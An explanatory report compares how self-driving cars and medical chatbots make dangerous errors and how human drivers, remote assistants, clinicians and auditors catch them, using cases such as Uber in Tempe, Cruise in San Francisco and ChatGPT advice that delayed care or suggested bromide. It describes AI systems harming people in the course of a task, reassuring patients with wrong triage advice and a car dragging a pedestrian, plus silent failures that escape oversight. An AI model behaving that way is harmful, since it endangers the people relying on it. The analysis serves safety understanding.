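# Dangerous errors by self-driving cars and medical chatbots: when a human must step in and how failures are caught

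## The two systems and the people who are meant to check them

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving while engaged, with no human expected to watch the road. A medical chatbot is a program that answers health questions in ordinary language. It may be a general product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, or one built for health. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and over 400,000 rides a week in *Advice, not control* (2026). OpenAI says more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about health, according to KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Both kinds of system make mistakes that can injure or kill, and people in several positions have the job of catching them.

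On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was loading pupils. Its software sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No" and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

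*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man who had double vision in the days after a heart procedure. He asked ChatGPT whether vision problems could follow such a procedure, was reassured by the answer and stayed at home. He called an ambulance about 24 hours later, when he had a third episode. Doctors diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke.

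Neither case ended in lasting harm. There was no crash in Austin, and the man left hospital after two days without any remaining deficit. But the human check failed at a different point in each. The Austin car's software did put the decision to a person, who got it wrong. In the medical case no clinician saw the exchange at all. The answer did include a line about informing his physician, then closed with the assurance that such disturbances mostly pass on their own. (The doctor who had performed the procedure had already called the symptoms harmless, so ChatGPT was not the man's only source of false comfort.)

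### How a driverless car decides what to do

A driverless car repeats the same cycle many times a second. Its sensors measure the surroundings, and software identifies objects such as cars, cyclists, pedestrians and traffic lights. The software then predicts where other road users will be over the next few seconds and plans a path and speed to fit those predictions. The car's computers turn the plan into steering, braking and acceleration.

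Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one commercial self-driving system. The software combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance by laser) over time rather than frame by frame. It produces a list of objects and a richer numerical description of the scene. Later components use both to predict what other road users will do and to generate possible trajectories for the car. A separate onboard validation layer checks a trajectory before the car follows it.

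An error in one step carries into the next. If the classifier mistakes a person crouching beside a parked van for part of the van, the prediction step will not predict any separate movement for that person, and the planner will treat the lane as clear. The validation layer may not help much. Waymo says its structured list of objects and road features makes this validation possible, but a check that relies on a list can't detect a collision with someone missing from it.

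Waymo's design also has a slower component, a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. It handles rare scenes whose meaning matters more than their geometry. In the company's example, a vehicle is burning beside an open lane, and the car should turn around even though the lane is physically clear. Such models are "too slow for real-time control" (Waymo, 2026) and lack spatial awareness, so the fast component has to manage the last second before a collision without them. A person in another city is slower still, so remote help suits a car that has already stopped or can safely stop.

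### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot works from the text of the conversation and has no sensors on the patient. Some products add the user's records or web search results to that text. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text until the answer is complete. Newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but they produce those steps in the same way.

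Companies shape those probabilities by training the network first on very large collections of text, then on examples and ratings that favour helpful and safe replies. The basic procedure has no step equivalent to taking a pulse or noticing that a patient looks grey. The network generates triage decisions, about how urgently a patient needs care and where, the same way it generates other text, unless the company has built a separate check around the model.

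The chatbot's answer depends heavily on what the user types. The man with double vision already suspected a stroke and hoped for a milder explanation, but he asked only whether visual disturbance is possible after catheter ablation (his procedure), without using the word "stroke". ChatGPT's answer that it is possible was literally correct. Saenger and colleagues later entered a version that reported the symptom and asked if it could be a stroke, and the answer was to seek care without delay. The model was ChatGPT 3.5, long since superseded, and comparing single answers is weak evidence of how often this happens. It does show the mechanism, which is that the patient knew the decisive fact but never gave it to the software.

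### Who has to watch the road

For cars, an engineering standard partly defines who checks the machine. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and only two of the boundaries between levels matter here.

At Level 2 and below, the human is the driver. The car may steer and brake by itself, but the person at the wheel "must constantly supervise", even with their feet off the pedals, according to the chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022). They must also be ready to take control "with or without warning", according to *Levels of Automation*, a summary by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group. Here, "driver assistance" means Level 2 systems. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the complete driving task, and SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related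 to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) reserves the term "automated driving system" for these levels.

The other boundary is between Level 3 and Level 4. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes Level 3 as a system that a person need not watch but must be available to take over from on request. At Level 4 nobody in the car has to do anything as long as the car stays within its service area, and Level 5 removes that limit. Waymo classes its cars as Level 4. A Level 4 car has to detect problems and bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a safe stopped state, without waiting for help.

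The levels assign duties, but they don't guarantee that a person required to watch is watching, or that a system required to ask for help will detect when it needs it.

### What each person can see and do

**The driver or safety driver.** The person at the wheel has the best view and the most control, because they see the road directly and can brake or steer at any moment, but they have little time to act. Takeover time runs from the request or hazard to the person's first effective control action. At 35 mph, the limit on the Austin street, a car travels about 16 metres every second, so it covers 47 metres during a three-second takeover. A safety driver has the same view and controls, but their job is to watch an automated driving system, usually one under test, and step in if it errs. This works only if the safety driver is paying attention. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car killed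 a woman crossing the road while its safety driver was looking away.

A remote assistant gives a driverless vehicle information or advice from elsewhere, while the vehicle keeps doing the driving. The assistant sees what the car transmits, typically only after the car's software has sent a request. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time in February 2026. If the whole fleet were on the road, each assistant would have about 43 vehicles, far too many to watch continuously.

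The time the assistant has to respond depends mostly on whether the car can wait. Average one-way transmission times range from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, judging by the company replies collected in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that is critical of the industry. A person will usually need longer than that just to understand the scene. If nobody replies, a truck from the freight company Aurora should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, according to Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026).

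A remote assistant can usually only give the vehicle advice. Companies told the senator's office that their vehicles would disregard unsafe guidance, but the Austin car followed a wrong answer. A few firms let remote staff do more. Tesla permits remote driving, in which a person elsewhere works the controls directly, at up to 10 mph. Waymo said in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) that only a US-based Event Response Team can move a stopped vehicle.

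The clinician who approves a chatbot's advice before it goes out reads the patient's message, the draft and perhaps the medical record, but cannot examine the patient. How long they can take depends on how urgent the illness is and how many other drafts are waiting. They have nearly complete control over the outcome, since they can rewrite the draft, discard it or telephone the patient, and nothing reaches the patient without their approval.

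A looser arrangement sends only some patients to a clinician. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compares two chatbots with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British urgent-care service. One test case was acute angle-closure glaucoma, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can destroy sight. Both chatbots got the case right. The NHS checker recommended a call with a nurse instead of sending the patient to the emergency department, but the nurse could have corrected that mistake.

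A clinician who audits a chatbot's advice reads finished conversations, sometimes knowing how the patient fared. The auditor can take their time, because the patient has already acted. If the audit comes quickly, the clinician may still be able to call the patient back. Otherwise, they can only change the product, and so the advice that later patients get. Audits also tend to be small. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, covers one study in which researchers reread 21 critical assessments and found no case of compromised safety. If those 21 cases were a random sample of wider use, the harm rate could still be as high as about 13 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

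Most people who ask a consumer chatbot about a symptom have nobody else to check its answer. The patient can feel the symptom, which no reviewer can, but often can't tell which details matter or how soon they need care. They can rephrase the question, or ignore the answer and seek care. In an experiment that KIOS reported, participants worked through medical scenarios with a chatbot, and only 43 percent made the right decision about what to do next. Two participants described the same life-threatening condition. One wrote that it was the worst headache they had ever had, and the chatbot told them to go to the emergency room. The other left that phrase out, and the chatbot told them to take aspirin and rest at home. OpenAI replied that the experiment used an older version of ChatGPT and that it has since addressed some of the concerns.

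In July 2026 a Florida man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, nearly killed him (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). No court has tested the claim, and OpenAI says its chatbot is not a replacement for medical professionals.

### The catch rate

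These positions are easier to compare with a single measure. The catch rate is the share of dangerous errors that a check stops before they do harm. For a check that depends on escalation, meaning that the machine passes a case to a person for a decision, it is the product of three shares:

catch rate = *e* × *r* × *t*

Here *e* is the share of dangerous errors that the system escalates to a person, *r* is the share of escalated errors that the person recognises, and *t* is the share of recognised errors that the person corrects in time.

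Suppose a system makes 1,000 dangerous errors and, using figures invented for illustration, *e* is 0.6, *r* is 0.7 and *t* is 0.9. The system escalates 600 errors, and the reviewer recognises 420 of them and corrects 378 in time. The catch rate is therefore 37.8 percent, although none of the three shares looks terrible by itself. Of the 622 errors that get through, the system never escalated 400, the reviewer saw but misjudged 180, and the correction came too late for 42.

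| Illustrative case | *e* | *r* | *t* | Caught | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 378 | 622 |
| Perfect reviewer, never late | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 600 | 400 |
| Every error escalated, same reviewer | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 630 | 370 |
| Every error escalated, overloaded reviewer | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 360 | 640 |

Even a reviewer who is always right and never late cannot catch the 400 errors that the system did not escalate. Better training, faster connections and more experienced clinicians do not reduce that number. Many of the 400 will be silent failures, errors that the system does not detect and therefore does not flag. From outside, a silent failure looks like normal operation. The car continues at its usual speed, or the chatbot's reply is worded as confidently as a correct one.

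The bottom row of the table shows the problem with escalating more cases. A system that escalates every dangerous error will probably also escalate many harmless cases, and a reviewer who has to check them all may recognise fewer of the dangerous errors. With *t* unchanged, escalating everything does worse than the starting point once *r* falls below 0.42. The risk comes partly from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss its errors, and partly from misjudgement. Investigators have not yet established why the Austin agent answered "No", but five other vehicles passed the same bus, so misjudging that scene was not unique to remote work.

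The positions differ mainly in which share is low. A clinician who must approve every draft has an *e* of 1 by design, and so in principle does a driver who never stops watching. Whether either of them catches an error then depends on recognizing it and having time to act. A remote assistant's *e* depends on the car's software. An auditor who reads a random 5 percent of conversations would find about 20 of the 400 unescalated errors, but *t* is close to zero for the patients in those conversations. When the patient is alone with the chatbot, *e* is zero unless the answer directs them to care.

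It is hard to put real numbers into the formula. All seven companies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned declined to disclose how often remote workers step in. Even a full count of those requests would not give *e*, because it would leave out the dangerous errors that never prompted one. Researchers can get around this by building test cases whose right answer they already know. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) did this in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They found that 33 of 64 responses to emergencies advised less urgent care than the patient needed, though those 64 came from only two clinical scenarios.

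## How a self-driving car misses or misreads a person

A self-driving car can harm a pedestrian in four ways. The software may detect the person but label them as something else. Another vehicle may hide the person until it is too late to stop. Glare, fog or dust may degrade the sensors without the software detecting the problem. Or the car may hit someone, misjudge the type of collision, and injure them further by moving again. All four have been documented, and in each case no warning reached a human in time to prevent the harm.

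### A wrong label: Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a prototype, and Uber had redesigned the parts that failed by the end of that year. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did in the last seconds, in enough detail to show how the car tracked her for more than five seconds and still hit her.

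Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, and the system reported no sensor faults during the trip. The first error was in how the system classified her.

Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted where the object would go, based partly on the usual goal for that class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would keep driving along that lane. It also used the object's tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already detected it. If the object's class changed, the software discarded this history and started again. An object classified as "other" had no goal. The software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

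| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
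| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The woman was walking towards the car's lane throughout, but nearly every time the software changed her label, it treated her as stationary again. Whenever a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software still predicted her path wrongly, because vehicles and bicycles normally travel along a lane and she was crossing it. Even labelling her correctly as a pedestrian might not have been enough. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their movement if the label held. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on test drives, so the situation was foreseeable.

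At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around an unknown object that was partly in its lane. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software detected an emergency but did not brake. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking force faster than 5 m/s³. The software then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, without alerting the operator. Uber added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason.

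After that second, the car braked if it could still avoid the collision within the same limits. Otherwise, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

The one-second pause gets most of the attention, but the braking limits had already imposed an earlier deadline. At 44.6 mph, a car that builds up braking at 5 m/s³ and never exceeds 7 m/s² needs about 42 metres to stop, which is about 2.1 seconds of travel. At 2.1 seconds before impact, the software's label was "bicycle" and its prediction was movement along the next lane. So by the time it predicted a collision, a full stop within its own limits was impossible, pause or no pause. (Slowing down earlier might still have given the woman time to walk clear.)

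The Volvo also had a factory system that could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was engaged. Volvo and Uber both considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk. Its factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. I would not rely on the exact count, because Volvo was simulating its own product with ideal sensors, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the NTSB says the pedestrian function worked. The NTSB's finding that Uber removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it does not depend on that count.

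The operator was the remaining safeguard, but her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The last glance began about six seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected the woman, and lasted about five seconds. The operator started to steer 0.02 seconds before the collision and braked 0.7 seconds after it. When police repeated the scene four nights later under the same lighting, an officer driving the same car could make out a stand-in wearing dark clothes from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so an ordinary driver would have done worse. Still, the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

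The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn. It filmed its operators but seldom checked the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber had removed the one-second pause, and braking could build up four times as fast. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, a second person rode in the car, and the top test speed fell from 45 to 25 mph. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. This is a fairly weak test,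 since the engineers already knew the case. The design change matters more than this result. Predictions in Waymo's current software also need not depend on a single label, since they draw on the numerical description of the scene as well.

### A child hidden by other cars: Santa Monica, 2026

Better labels cannot help a car respond to a person its sensors cannot yet detect. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car was empty after dropping off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It turned left into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite direction. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth vehicle, moved to the front of it and crossed quickly behind a large Chevrolet SUV. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front-right headlight, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped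 Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo contacted the road safety regulator NHTSA the same day, as it says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the company defends the car by saying it reacted quickly, slowing from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo says a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If those figures are right, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14 mph, because impact energy rises with the square of the speed. The figure for the human driver comes from Waymo's own model, which the company describes as peer-reviewed, and the NTSB has not published an impact speed.

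But the comparison takes the approach speed as given. It asks who would have braked better from 17 mph, and leaves out whether a careful driver would have been doing 17 mph there at all. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. For a car that brakes steadily:

(impact speed)² = (starting speed)² − 2 × deceleration × braking distance

By Waymo's figures, braking reduced the square of the car's speed by about 17² − 6² = 253, in mph squared. With the same braking over the same distance, a car that started below about 16 mph, such as one going 15 mph, would have stopped before reaching the girl. This calculation is rough, because a slower car would also have been somewhere else when she ran out. Even so, approaching 2 mph slower could have mattered about as much as the quick reaction did.

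The collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, so the car was well within the speed limit, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the memo that opened the regulator's investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A driver could take all of these as reasons to go slower than the limit, even with no child in view. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor, told KQED that Waymo cars keep to the limit in school zones while many humans do not, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl much more. That is a fair point about typical drivers, but it doesn't show that 17 mph was the right speed beside the double-parked vehicles.

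Critics in Santa Monica called for a suspension of Waymo's service, while some local advocates sided with the company, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of the case on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. According to its memo, the agency will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, how Waymo's cars should behave around school zones, and what the company did after the impact. The NTSB, which was already looking into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, was also still investigating the Santa Monica case in early September 2026 and had not determined a probable cause. Neither agency has answered the question about speed in its published account.

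### Cameras that lose the road: Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system despite its name, and it relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to warn the driver when the cameras' view becomes too poor. NHTSA is investigating whether that software fails in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

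This kind of failure happens when the cameras lose sight of something important and the monitoring software does not detect the loss, so the driver gets no warning. With a warning, the driver may have time to act. The driver is still supposed to be watching, but low sun that washes out a camera can also dazzle a person.

NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation in October 2024 based on four crashes. It had identified nine by 18 March 2026, when it moved to the next stage, an engineering analysis. In the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the collision, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). One of the nine crashes, on 28 November 2023, killed a pedestrian, as Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*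 reports.

Tesla reported the fatal crash to the regulator, NHTSA, on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also said publicly that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the glare problem. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

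The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million in the earlier stage (NHTSA, 2026). The agency was also looking at six more crashes that might be related, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which cites Reuters.

On 2 July NHTSA sent Tesla its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The regulator asks how long the system takes to detect that something is obscuring its view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot detect at all. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It also requests everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", though the letter reveals little of what that document contains.

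Tesla asked for more time, and on 6 August NHTSA gave it until 23 September to answer eight of the questions (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The eight include the questions about photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the details of each crash, which will probably produce the most informative answers.

Nine crashes among more than three million vehicles don't show how often FSD fails in poor visibility. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, so the true number could be higher. Calculating a rate would also require figures like the monthly mileage in each driving mode, which NHTSA has requested. There is even less evidence about pedestrians. Several of the crashes involved a vehicle ahead that FSD lost track of or never detected, and only one is known to have killed a pedestrian.

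The regulator also has not concluded that radar would have prevented them. The Tempe crash supports the general case for a second type of sensor, because radar and lidar detected the woman more than three seconds before she became visible in the camera recordings. But extra sensors don't guarantee that a car will avoid a person, since Uber's car had cameras, radar and lidar and still hit her.

### After the impact: San Francisco, 2023

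On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco, throwing her into the lane of a driverless car, and fled. The driverless car, which belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, ran over her and then dragged her about 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

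A Cruise car had tracked a woman for over half a minute. She entered the crosswalk against the signal, and while she was crossing the car's lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would clear the lane before it arrived. She did, but traffic then blocked her way in the next lane. Almost five seconds before the Cruise car hit her, its predicted paths for her and a Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not account for that possibility. Two seconds after that prediction, the Nissan struck her in view of the Cruise car's camera, and the software soon lost track of her.

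The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have avoided contact. The car sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. By then it was responding to an obstacle that it had not identified but treated as a possible person. This was an improvement on Uber's 2018 software, which treated unknown objects as stationary.

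The second failure began once the car had stopped. As the woman came close to the front of the car, its bodywork blocked much of the lidar's view of her. The software misidentified the collision as a side impact, and the car responded as Cruise had designed it to after such a collision, by pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move. The car set off again one twentieth of a second after stopping, with the woman underneath.

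One front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The wheel slip eventually triggered a fault response that stopped the car, but the software still had not recognised that a person was under it. Without that response, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

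Remote staff could not have prevented this, because the car was already pulling over without their input when they connected to its video and audio, within five seconds of the impact. Koopman concludes that they seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise's investigation could not establish exactly what they saw. Cruise first graded the event as a minor collision, and it was a bystander who called 911.

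Cruise made its cars move promptly because stranded robotaxis had blocked streets in San Francisco and angered the city. The software didn't need to track the pedestrian perfectly to detect that the car had just hit something that might be a person, though some Cruise staff thought it unrealistic to expect it to track her through such an unusual collision. Exponent acknowledged that an alert human driver would have realised there was an impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman argues that after any detected collision, the car should wait briefly for remote assistance and should not move at all until the software has accounted for everyone nearby, including anyone who might be under the car.

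Waymo's response to the Santa Monica collision was closer to stopping and waiting. The car stayed in its lane, a remote assistant in Michigan called 911, and the assistant directed the car to the kerb only later. Staying still can also do harm. KQED reported that in Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a Waymo car stopped on the foot of a teenager who was getting out and remained there until emergency crews lifted it. Waymo said the teenager had opened the door at 35 mph and tried to leave before the car stopped. A rule to stop and wait is safer than a rule to pull over, but under either rule the car still needs to know where the person is.

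### What Cruise told the authorities

Cruise's accounts over the following month varied with the audience. The table follows Koopman's summary of the Quinn Emanuel report.

| Date in 2023 | Audience | What Cruise disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October | City officials | Full video, and a discussion of the dragging |
| 3 October | California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | No mention of the dragging, according to the DMV. The law firm's report points to internet problems and a failure to raise the subject |
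| 3 October | NHTSA, in a meeting | No full showing of the video and no discussion of the dragging, although Cruise reportedly sent the agency the full video |
| 3 October | News media | Video that ended at the moment of impact |
| 3 and 11 October | NHTSA, in written reports | No mention of the dragging |
| 13 to 16 October | California DMV | Full video |
| 2 November | NHTSA, in a 30-day report | The dragging, along with a recall of 950 vehicles |

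More than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time the company first met with regulators. The law firm attributed the incomplete first written report to a paralegal working with little oversight. But Koopman points out that internal messages show the deputy general counsel and the communications director approving a draft that left out the dragging.

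The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging in their first meeting, as the company acknowledged. The chief executive resigned, the company dismissed nine executives, and it laid off 24 percent of its staff in December, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

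Most of what the public knows about the case comes from investigators whom Cruise paid. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report contains almost nothing about dealings between the two companies. Parts of Exponent's report are heavily redacted. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, which makes their admissions, such as those about what an alert human driver would have done, more credible than their excuses.

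## How a medical chatbot comes to give dangerous advice

A medical chatbot can give dangerous advice when a user leaves out a key symptom and the chatbot doesn't ask about it. Uber's car in Tempe, by contrast, had sensor data on the woman it hit. Even when a chatbot has the facts, it may identify the danger but still advise waiting, accept a false premise, make something up, or leave out a step the patient needs.

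### Symptoms that never reach the chatbot

The two headache messages that KIOS reported come from an experiment by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), described in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. (LLMs are large language models, the networks that generate a chatbot's text.) They gave each of 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios in which the participant was the patient. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for every scenario, and four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the relevant conditions.

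The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS site. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios with no participant in between.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
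| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

When given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition in nearly every case. They did so much less often in conversation, which suggests that participants had not passed on everything that mattered. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition about half as often as the conversations did. The chatbots suggested about two conditions per conversation on average, and only 34 percent of these were correct. Participants' final lists were 38.7 percent correct, barely better than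 if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked, but the other nine never did. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited the chatbot's likely replies.

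The headache scenario described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding around the brain that can kill within hours. Its typical warning sign is a sudden headache that is the worst the person has ever had, and one of the two users left that detail out. Bean and colleagues reasonably present the pair as an inconsistency in the model, because two very similar messages led to opposite advice. The chatbot also had some reason to answer differently, since the missing detail matters a great deal to a diagnosis. But a doctor who heard about a severe headache without it would ask how quickly the pain began before recommending rest.

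The researchers collected these conversations between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models would probably do better when given the full scenario. It is less certain that their users would also do better, since a lack of knowledge was not the main problem in 2024. The participants were healthy people playing a part. Someone in real pain might describe it more accurately, or might be too frightened to describe it well.

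Testing a chatbot with simulated patients instead of people can mislead. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it chose the right course of action 57.3 percent of the time, compared with about 43 percent for people. Its scores for naming conditions were unrelated to the human scores on the same scenarios.

### A question the chatbot did not ask

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department because he feared his neighbour was poisoning him. Over the next day he became more paranoid and began to see and hear things that were not there. After he tried to escape, doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold and gave him an antipsychotic drug.

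His blood tests appeared to show far too much chloride, but the hospital's standard test can register bromide as chloride. A dedicated test later measured 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early 20th century when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide. He recovered during a three-week stay and was still well two weeks after he went home.

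Once he had improved, the man explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, so he decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He said he had read in ChatGPT's responses that bromide can replace chloride. His doctors thought this probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning.

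The man's doctors never saw the conversation. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, but they do not know what he asked, whether he mentioned food, or whether he ignored a warning in the answer. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible but does not confirm it. Giving up chloride was his own idea, and ChatGPT at most suggested the substitute.

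If the chatbot's reply to the man was like the one it gave his doctors, it may have been accurate as chemistry. The danger came from how he meant to use the answer, which a single question would have revealed. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

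### Naming the danger and advising a wait

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product meant to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". Within days, Ramaswamy and colleagues began testing how well it did this. They gave the chatbot a clear description of each patient, often with test results, so missing symptoms could not explain most of its errors.

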